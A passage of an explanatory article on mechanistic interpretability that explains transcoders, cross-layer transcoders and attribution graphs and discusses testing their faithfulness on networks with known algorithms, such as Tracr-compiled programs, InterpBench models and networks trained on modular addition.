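# Small networks with known algorithms as tests of transcoders and replacement models

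## Transcoders, replacement models and what it means to be faithful

A transcoder is a neural-network layer that imitates one layer of a larger network, with only a few of its many units active at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computation of neural networks in terms people can follow, train transcoders on large language models, put them in place of the original layers and trace how their units feed into one another to produce an answer. The resulting diagrams describe this replacement model. It is hard to establish whether they also describe the original model, because nobody knows its algorithm in advance. With a small network whose algorithm is known, researchers can train a transcoder, read off the steps and compare them with the steps the network takes.

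### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it standing. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the MLP step at layer $l$ and token $t$ is

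$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the vector after the attention heads have made their additions. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is the residual stream, and in the usual jargon a layer "reads from" it and "writes to" it. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest score marks the likeliest next token.

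The MLP first uses a matrix to map the vector to a larger set of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. The simplest such function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A second matrix maps the result back to the original size. The nonlinearity makes the MLP useful but hard to trace, because the effect of one part of the input depends on which neurons the other parts have switched on.

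Neurons are poor units for describing a network because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", that the network stores as a direction in its vector space. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and measuring along one of them picks up traces of the others. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are present at once. Papers on transcoders also call a single unit of a transcoder a feature, because researchers hope each unit will capture one such property.

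### Transcoders

The standard tool for pulling features apart had been the sparse autoencoder, which takes the activations at one point in a network and rebuilds them from a small number of learned directions. It gives a vocabulary for what a vector contains. It gives much less help with what the next MLP does to that vector: Dunefsky and colleagues point out that tracing one autoencoder feature to another through an MLP can mean following an unmanageable number of neurons, and that the answer holds only for the input at hand. They took up an idea that two earlier papers had proposed but not explored, and trained a sparse layer to do the MLP's job:

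$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP and $z(x)$ lists the activations of the transcoder's features, of which there are usually far more than $x$ has dimensions. Each feature has an encoder vector, one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, that determines how strongly it activates on a given input. It also has a decoder vector, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the transcoder scales by that activation and adds to the output. Training minimises

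$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all activations times a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on an input.

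What this buys for circuit analysis is a clean formula. If feature $i$ sits in an earlier layer than feature $j$, its direct contribution to $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i(x)\,\left(f_{\text{dec},i} \cdot f_{\text{enc},j}\right)$$

Unlike the activation $z_i$, the dot product of the two vectors does not depend on the input. If a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature on one sentence, the dot products therefore show whether a feature for English surnames would drive it too, without testing every sentence, provided the transcoder approximates the MLP well.

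Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one of these models, they judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder. To measure fidelity, they replaced one MLP with its transcoder and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. This tests outputs but doesn't show how the transcoder computes them.

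### Cross-layer transcoders

The design above is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), whose features write only to the output of their own layer. In a deep model, it tends to give long, repetitive circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) reports a path of length seven on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. Successive layers may be computing one feature jointly, without passing intermediate results between them, which is called cross-layer superposition. In many models, the residual stream also grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the network has to keep amplifying whatever it will need later.

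Their remedy was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for each layer after it. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output $y^{\ell}$ is a sum over all source layers up to and including $\ell$:

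$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged above a threshold and returns zero below it. The output of the third MLP, for instance, is the sum of what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Since the layers share this work, they have to train together, on a loss that adds up over the whole network:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

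The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features. The norm inside the tanh covers the concatenation of all of a feature's decoder vectors, so an active feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. Circuits were shorter with CLTs than with PLTs. On an analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with PLTs to 2.3 with a CLT.

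The drawback of CLTs is their size. For a model of $L$ layers, a CLT has $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, while PLTs need only $L$ of each, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). At 18 layers and equal numbers of features, the CLT is a little over five times as large. Ameisen and colleagues maintain that a CLT needs fewer features for the same quality, which offsets much of the difference in size.

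### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model is a network whose MLPs have all been swapped for transcoders, while its attention heads run as usual. Errors accumulate because each transcoder after the first receives a residual stream that earlier ones have distorted. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The sample left out easy cases, since it contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues add that the figure comes from short sequences on a small model and measures only agreement on the top-ranked token.

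Half is too little to explain a particular answer, so researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, which fix how much each token draws on each earlier one; the denominators that the model uses to rescale its vectors; and, at every layer, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. Then they hold the patterns and denominators constant and add the differences back in as error terms. These terms correct everything the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, so the local replacement model always matches the original exactly, and the match is no test of the transcoder. Even a transcoder with no active features would produce an exact match, because the error terms would make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which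 applies the method to the Qwen-3 family of language models, notes that the match holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to it.

With attention and rescaling frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the activation functions of the features themselves, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. An attribution graph lays out these effects for a single prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the edge has the weight

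$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The matrix $J$ is a Jacobian. Its entries give how much each number in the residual stream at one place changes with each number at another, when every nonlinear part of the original model is held fixed. The formula starts from the activation of $s$, carries everything $s$ writes before layer $\ell_t$ along the frozen paths, and takes the dot product of the result with the encoder vector of $t$. The edges into a feature add up to the input to its activation function.

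Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". Even a short prompt can have a full graph with millions of edges, so they prune it, typically keeping about a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

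The graphs have two built-in gaps. Error nodes feed other nodes but have no inputs, so influence can't be traced back past them. A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku's graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

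The open-source package circuit-tracer builds such graphs, taking a minute or two per prompt on a model with 14 billion parameters, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training CLTs, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to a model that generates images. However, Barez and colleagues count only a handful of studies that use CLTs, which they attribute to the difficulty of training them at scale.

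### What counts as faithful

*DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs of its image model with transcoders, without error terms, and compared pictures from 512 prompts. The replacement preserved composition and style but degraded fine detail. The paper concludes from this that its transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". This common inference is weaker than it looks, because similar pictures only show that the two models have similar outputs, while a circuit is a claim about how a model produces its outputs.

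*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, uses sorting algorithms to show that different procedures can produce the same output. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort moves one number at a time into place and passes through 2, 3, 4, 1, while merge sort orders each pair first and passes through 3, 4, 1, 2. Both end with the same list, so comparing final lists cannot distinguish them. Olah thinks this worry arose with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, and if its features are readable and rebuild the vector, it is valid as a description of those contents. A transcoder replaces a calculation, and it can have readable features and a low error while calculating in a different way from the original.

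Transcoders have to do more than match the original model's final output. They are trained to match the output of every layer, which is like requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after each step. Programs that agree this closely are probably the same program, and Olah accepts that a transcoder has little room to diverge. However, the comparison covers only the training inputs, so a transcoder with no error on those could still compute a different function on other inputs. There can also be several ways to get from input to output within a single layer. Olah gives the example of a transcoder that learns a special feature for one frequent input, which the original treats like any other. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has even more freedom because it can produce a late layer's output from features it read much earlier. It can therefore match every layer's output while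 leaving out a step that the original depends on.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the stricter property that the replacement reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original. Low error at each layer is evidence of this but doesn't guarantee it. A circuit can also be faithful but hard to read. Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity, and a transcoder that splits one property across many narrow features may fail only at simplicity.

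For a language model, the best available check is to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, insert the result into the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an example from the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph shows an intermediate "Texas" feature. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this as real evidence because the effect appears in the original model, but they note that the manipulated feature still belongs to the transcoder.

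Broader measurements show partial agreement. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, their responses pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), then diverged over the following layers. They also acknowledge that with attention frozen, a graph's direct edges are almost certain to pass an intervention test, because the edges and the test rely on the same linear arithmetic. The graph could realistically fail only on indirect effects, where one feature drives a second that drives a third.

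None of this settles which of two replacement models is faithful when they differ. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another over several layers. In the CLT graph they do not. If the original model works the way the PLT graph shows, the CLT is unfaithful on this point, as its makers acknowledge, but the original model's mechanism isn't known, so no one can check.

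### Tests with a known answer

Shi and colleagues describe the same obstacle across the field: the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers judge recovered features indirectly, by how well a verbal label predicts their activity or by what happens when someone edits them. These indirect measures can mislead, as in an experiment the survey cites where sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of them.

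In a known-answer test, the researcher takes a network whose algorithm is already known, trains a transcoder on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs exactly as for a language model, and compares the resulting circuit with the real one. If the transcoder matches the outputs but the circuits differ, the difference can't be attributed to not knowing how the original network works.

A failure in such a test shows that the training objective, as people use it, allows a wrong answer even where the right one is simple and available. Olah uses his memorising transcoder to show this, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small Boolean network whose two-step circuit a CLT rewrote as single steps. Such a failure does not show how often the error occurs in a language model, where the data are far more varied and the features far more numerous. A critic can also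 object that the toy made the shortcut unusually advantageous, by repeating a few inputs constantly or providing many spare features. Answering that objection requires varying those conditions and observing when the error appears.

A transcoder that recovers a known circuit shows only that the method can work for a network of that size and kind, with that data and sparsity penalty. It doesn't show that the method can handle arrangements the test network lacked, such as heavy superposition, which a language model may contain. A mismatch with the known algorithm counts against the transcoder if someone set the network's weights by hand, but if the algorithm was inferred by earlier reverse engineering, the mistake may lie in that work.

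## Ways to obtain a network whose algorithm is known

Researchers obtain a network whose algorithm is known in four ways: they write its weights by hand, compile a program into weights, train the network to follow prescribed steps, or train it freely and then work out what it learned. The later methods on this list tend to give networks that look more like language models, but they also leave more doubt about the algorithm, which makes the test less reliable.

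### Weights set by hand

The most direct way is to choose every weight, so that the researcher knows what each neuron computes. The Boolean network that a CLT misdescribed was built this way. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gets a similar guarantee from an architecture in which each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors.

Writing weights by hand is practical only for small networks or simple rules, because someone has to find weights that work. Ordinary training might also never produce such a network, though hand-written and learned weights occasionally agree. For example, *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) describes a formula by Gromov that gives a two-layer network wave-shaped weights for modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Networks trained on the task typically learn wave-shaped weights too.

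### Programs compiled into a transformer

A compiler makes it possible to build larger networks without working out each weight. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present one that turns short programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to mirror what a transformer can do. RASP has two kinds of variable. A sequence holds one value per token, and a selector marks, for each token, which tokens it should draw on. There are also two kinds of instruction:

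- An elementwise operation changes the value at each token separately. Tracr turns it into an MLP.
- A select-aggregate operation moves information between tokens. The select step builds a selector, and the aggregate step averages a sequence over the marked tokens. Tracr turns the pair into an attention head.

Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

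```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "xacx", the compiled network runs as follows:

| Part of the network | What it does | Values it writes for x, a, c, x |
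|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing | none |
| MLP 1 | computes is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | averages is_x over the tokens so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | none |

The idle parts exist because the architecture alternates attention and MLPs and always starts with attention. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

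Tracr first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each sequence can contain. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies. Each sequence gets its own dimensions of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and keeps them throughout the network. A sequence whose values come from a fixed set, such as letters, gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value. A numerical sequence gets a single dimension. Researchers can therefore read the program's state directly from the residual stream after each layer.

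*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a collection of 121 such programs generated by GPT-4, and notes that Tracr's rule for assigning layers often makes networks deeper than they need to be. Compiled networks also make it possible to test a method down to individual neurons. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) used them to check a method that learns which parts of a network it can remove. For programs that copy, reverse and swap tokens, the method recovered every neuron of the compiled circuit. A fourth program was faulty, with an accuracy of 42% once compiled, and the pruned circuit reproduced that behaviour too.

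### Which programs would test a cross-layer transcoder

The fraction-of-"x" program gives a CLT very little to imitate, because a CLT replaces only the MLPs and the averaging happens in an attention head. The CLT only has to imitate the check for "x", which one feature can do with an encoder that reads the dimension for "x" and a decoder that writes to is_x. No later MLP does anything, so the CLT has no step to skip and nothing to write to later layers.

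Lindner and colleagues' sorting program has the same limitation. For each token, it counts the smaller tokens in the sequence, which gives the token's place in the sorted order. The attention head can only average, so it produces $x = 1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the count. The MLP recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$, so an average of 1/4 gives a count of 3. Another attention head then moves each token to its place, and the last MLP again does nothing.

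Compiled programs are also poor tests for the false memorisation that Olah describes. Tracr builds MLPs for letters and other fixed values as lookup tables. Its MLPs for numbers sort the input into narrow ranges and look up an output for each range. A transcoder with one feature per input value would therefore describe these MLPs correctly.

To test whether a CLT will skip a step, a program needs two MLP steps at the same token, with the later one using the earlier one's result. For a feature in the earlier layer to predict the final result and write it directly, everything that determines that result must be present at the token before the earlier MLP runs. If an attention head brings in a needed value from another token between the two steps, the CLT cannot take this shortcut.

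Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so writing two in a row won't produce such a network. One way to keep them separate is to place an attention step between them in which each token selects only itself. Suppose the tokens are the digits 0 to 7. MLP 1 computes the remainder after division by 4, the attention head copies the remainder from each token to itself, and MLP 2 writes "yes" if the remainder is 1 or 2 and "no" otherwise. For the digit 5, the remainder is 1 and the answer is "yes". A CLT could learn these two steps, or it could learn features in the first layer that recognise the digit and write both the remainder and the answer. The second solution would match both MLP outputs exactly with fewer active features, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

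### The autoencoder study on compiled programs

The closest published experiment used sparse autoencoders and looked only at attention. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) wanted a fast way to find the attention heads that take part in a task. They trained an autoencoder on the heads' outputs for ten examples, five ordinary examples of the task and five in which a small change to the text removed the correct answer. For each head, they recorded the most active autoencoder feature on each example and counted the features that appeared only on the ordinary examples. They classified heads with many such features as part of the circuit.

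The method had a ROC AUC of 1.0 on each of four Tracr programs: reversing a list, computing the fraction of previous tokens, sorting, and sorting by frequency. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen part of the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen part outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The perfect score means little because of how O'Neill and Bui made the contrasting examples. A compiled network does only one task, so no change to the text switches its circuit off, and they altered the network's internal vectors instead. An attention head has three weight matrices, called query, key and value, which determine where it reads from and what information it copies. O'Neill and Bui set the vector a matrix produces to zero if the matrix had non-zero weights, and added random noise to the vector if the matrix was all zeros. The alterations therefore depended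 on the weights that define the circuit, so the data already contained the answer the method was meant to find. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that good performance was to be expected here. On two tasks in the language model GPT-2 Small, where they altered only the text, the method's scores for individual heads were 0.85 and 0.82.

Even without that leak, the experiment would provide little evidence about transcoders. A method can find the right attention components by answering yes or no for each item on a short list that the architecture supplies. To recover an MLP's algorithm, it has to find the units itself and establish what each one reads, what it writes and which later unit uses the result. A method can list the right components and still be wrong about what they compute.

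### Training a network to follow a given algorithm

Compiled weights also differ greatly from learned ones. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that the task uses only a small portion of the activations. An interpretability method could do well by relying on these properties and then fail on a language model. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

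The Tracr paper tried to make its networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. It trained a single matrix to map all the variables into fewer dimensions and kept the other weights fixed. The fraction-of-"x" network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. The sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. It seemed to store each token's target position as a number instead of as one of several fixed values. The compressed sorting network therefore reached the right answers through different intermediate results, and the program no longer described it exactly.

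Gupta and colleagues instead train a new network and make the intermediate results part of the training. They build on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. IIT starts from a high-level model, a graph of the steps the network should follow, and assigns each step to a part of the network. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of the sum $a + b + c$. A network could add $a$ and $b$ first and then $c$, or add all three at once, and correct answers don't reveal which it does.

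IIT settles this by swapping activations between inputs. Say the graph prescribes adding $a$ and $b$ first. The trainer runs the network on 2, 3, 4, but replaces the activations of the part assigned to $a + b$ with those from a run on 5, 1, 8. If that part really carries $a + b$, the network now has 6 in place of 5 and should output 10. The loss is

$$\text{Loss}\left(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\right)$$

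where $M^H$ is the high-level model and $M^L$ the network in training. $\text{IntInv}$ stands for the output on a base input $b$ after the swap, with the swapped activations coming from a source input $s$. $V^H$ is a step in the graph and $\Pi(V^H)$ the part of the network assigned to it.

This leaves a loophole. IIT never disturbs the parts of the network without an assigned step, so they are free to do some of the work. Gupta and colleagues found that this happens in practice: in networks trained with IIT, parts outside the intended circuit affected the output. Their strict version (SIIT) adds a loss for those parts,

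$$\text{Loss}\left(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\right)$$

where $V^L$ is an unassigned part and $y_b$ the correct answer for the base input. The penalty applies whenever a swap in an unassigned part changes the answer. A third term rewards correct answers without any swap.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers, 85 of them following Tracr programs and one following a simplified circuit from GPT-2. The main 16 models reached 100% on both kinds of swap on validation data. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and this added realism seems to affect how methods of finding circuits compare. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better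 ($p \approx 0.0004$).

The algorithm is somewhat less certain than with a compiled network. Unassigned parts don't affect the answer for inputs like those in training, but they may for other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set the activations of unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping them, some outputs changed. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

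For transcoders, the larger problem is that SIIT assigns steps to whole attention heads and whole MLPs. Training determines what an MLP contributes, but not which neurons produce that contribution or how. An InterpBench model with at least two MLPs that carry out steps of its program could show whether a CLT keeps the connection between them, but not whether the features inside either MLP are correct. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because each model performs a single task and has too few true features, and the same objection applies to transcoders. They suggest training more finely, by assigning steps to subspaces of the activations.

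To address the problem of too few features, Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several known circuits into one network, with all the circuits running through the same MLP. They hoped this would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as in language models, but had no time to check. They also changed the strict loss. Gupta and colleagues disturb one unassigned part at a time, which might let two such parts back each other up. To prevent this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso disturb a random subset of the unassigned parts, half of them on average.

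### Reverse-engineering a trained network

Unlike a language model, none of these networks learned its own algorithm. To test a transcoder on a network that did, researchers first have to work out the algorithm by other means. The best-studied case is modular addition, where sums wrap round at some number $p$. With $p = 7$, 5 + 4 gives 2.

Small networks trained on this task often show grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising. In one network that Lin (2025) trained for *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, accuracy on unseen sums rose from 0 to 100% within about 25 passes through the data, when accuracy on the training sums was already perfect. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, that by the time a small transformer generalises, it has learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle.

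The network places each number $a$ at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is called a frequency. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. For every possible answer $c$, the network then computes

$$\cos(\omega(a + b - c))$$

and, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the method, chooses the $c$ with the highest value. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. For 5 + 4 with $p = 7$, the scores are as follows, with the cosines added up where there are several frequencies:

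| Candidate $c$ | $k = 1$ only | $k = 1$ and 2 | $k = 1$, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency gives 2 the highest score, but its lead over 1 and 3 is only 0.38. A second frequency increases the lead to 1.60. With all three, every wrong answer has the same low score. Higher frequencies would only repeat these three.

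The network still needs a way to add angles, and for that it has to multiply:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

An MLP can use its nonlinearity to compute products. If the activation function squares its input, for example, $(u+v)^2$ contains the product $2uv$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes what each neuron learns in a two-layer network with $p = 23$ and 512 neurons. Each neuron learns a single frequency. Its input weights follow a cosine wave of that frequency shifted by a phase $\varphi$, and its output weights follow one shifted by $2\varphi$.

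The reason for the doubling is easiest to see with a squaring activation. The neuron's product term contains $\cos(\omega(a+b) + 2\varphi)$. Multiplying this by the output weight $\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)$ gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which doesn't depend on $\varphi$, plus terms that do. The neurons' phases are spread evenly round the circle, so when the network sums over its neurons, the terms that depend on $\varphi$ cancel and the $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ terms add up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters.

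The algorithm differs from network to network. Lin trained an MLP and a one-layer transformer on modular addition with $p = 29$. The MLP used all 14 available frequencies. The transformer used only a few, which depended on the random starting weights and were 1 and 12 in the run Lin examined. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, also rely on a sparse set of frequencies. They still work when one frequency is removed but fail as more are removed. Ground truth therefore has to be established for each trained network. A transcoder that finds only frequencies 1 and 12 would be right about Lin's transformer but would miss most of the MLP's algorithm.

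Lin's experiments also show how to score a method against such an algorithm. The method tested analyzes how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, and produces a set of candidate feature directions. It is not a transcoder. For the MLP, one group of directions overlapped with the waves for $a$, scoring 27.5 out of a possible 28, and another overlapped with the waves for $a + b$, scoring 26.5. Random directions scored about 1.8. This establishes that the method finds the right variables, but not that it connects them in the right order.

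Reverse-engineered explanations can be incomplete. Lindner and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Later work had to modify the accepted explanation of them, even for small networks without MLPs. The explanation of modular addition has held up better. When Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of their transformer with an idealised version of the algorithm, its performance could even improve, which Lindner and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the explanation. But He and colleagues argued in 2026 that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine into a solution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports periodic features for addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, so these features also occur outside toy networks.

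### The missing test on compiled and grokked networks

Several differently worded searches of the preprint literature found no study that trained a transcoder or CLT on a Tracr network or on a network that had grokked modular addition, though an informal write-up may exist. Both kinds of network are freely available or take little compute to train, so the experiment is feasible. The experiment described below is a proposal, and its expected results are conjecture.

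For CLTs, the digit program above would be a good start. It has only 8 tokens and short sequences, so the tester can compare the transcoder with the network on every possible input. The tester would train PLTs and CLTs on the compiled network over a range of sparsity penalties, dictionary sizes and random seeds, then confirm, before any other test, that they reproduce the output of both MLPs.

The main measurement would be an intervention on the remainder. For the digit 5, the tester overwrites the remainder 1 with 3 after MLP 1 has written it. In the compiled network, the answer must change from "yes" to "no". If the replacement model's answer also changes, it uses the remainder as the original does, but if its answer stays "yes", it has skipped that step. The tester could also measure how much of the answer's attribution passes through the remainder and how much bypasses it, since a transcoder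 may use both routes.

Two variants of the network would help to interpret the result. In one, the attention head fetches the previous token's remainder instead of the current token's. A CLT feature in the first layer then has no access to the value that MLP 2 uses, so the CLT cannot take the shortcut. If a CLT skips the step in the digit program but keeps it in this variant, the likely cause is the shortcut rather than a general difficulty with compiled weights.

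In the other variant, the tester edits MLP 2 so that it ignores the remainder and looks up the answer from the digit, which is still in the residual stream. On every normal input, this network has the same MLP inputs and outputs as the two-step one. A transcoder trains only on these inputs and outputs, so with the same settings and seed, training produces the same transcoder for both networks, even though they compute the answer differently. Its circuit must therefore be wrong for at least one of them. This is true of both PLTs and CLTs, and it follows from the training objective without any experiment. Success on the two-step network alone could therefore be luck, so a fair score has to include both networks.

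In the digit program, a CLT would probably skip the remainder at all but the weakest sparsity penalties, but keep that step when the value comes from another token. A PLT can't write the answer early, but its second-layer features can read the digit, the remainder or both, and training does little to favor the remainder. They would probably read a mixture, so the intervention would change the answer only partly. The result is harder to predict for a network with superposition. One way to find out would be to repeat the experiment on an SIIT-trained version of the same program.

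Modular addition would instead test whether a transcoder memorises input pairs rather than copying the network's algorithm. The networks described above have only one MLP, so a CLT has no later layer to write to and is the same as a PLT. With $p = 113$, a common choice, there are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and a transcoder could in principle use one feature for each. The network's own neurons follow waves that are positive over large parts of the input range, so a faithful copy would have many features active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The tester would train the transcoder on some of the pairs and check its error on the rest, where a lookup table fails. The tester would also check whether each feature's activation, plotted against $a$ and $b$, repeats at the frequencies this particular network uses. A weak penalty would probably give wave-like features close to the original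 neurons, and a strong one would give features that respond to a few pairs each. How much their reconstruction errors would differ is an open question.

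## The absolute-value network and false memorisation

Olah's example of a memorising transcoder comes from a simpler test than modular addition. He trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes absolute values. He calls his August 2025 note very preliminary and has low confidence in its claims, but the mechanism he describes is simple enough to check by hand.

### The network and its exact solution

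The network takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs. For each coordinate $i$,

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

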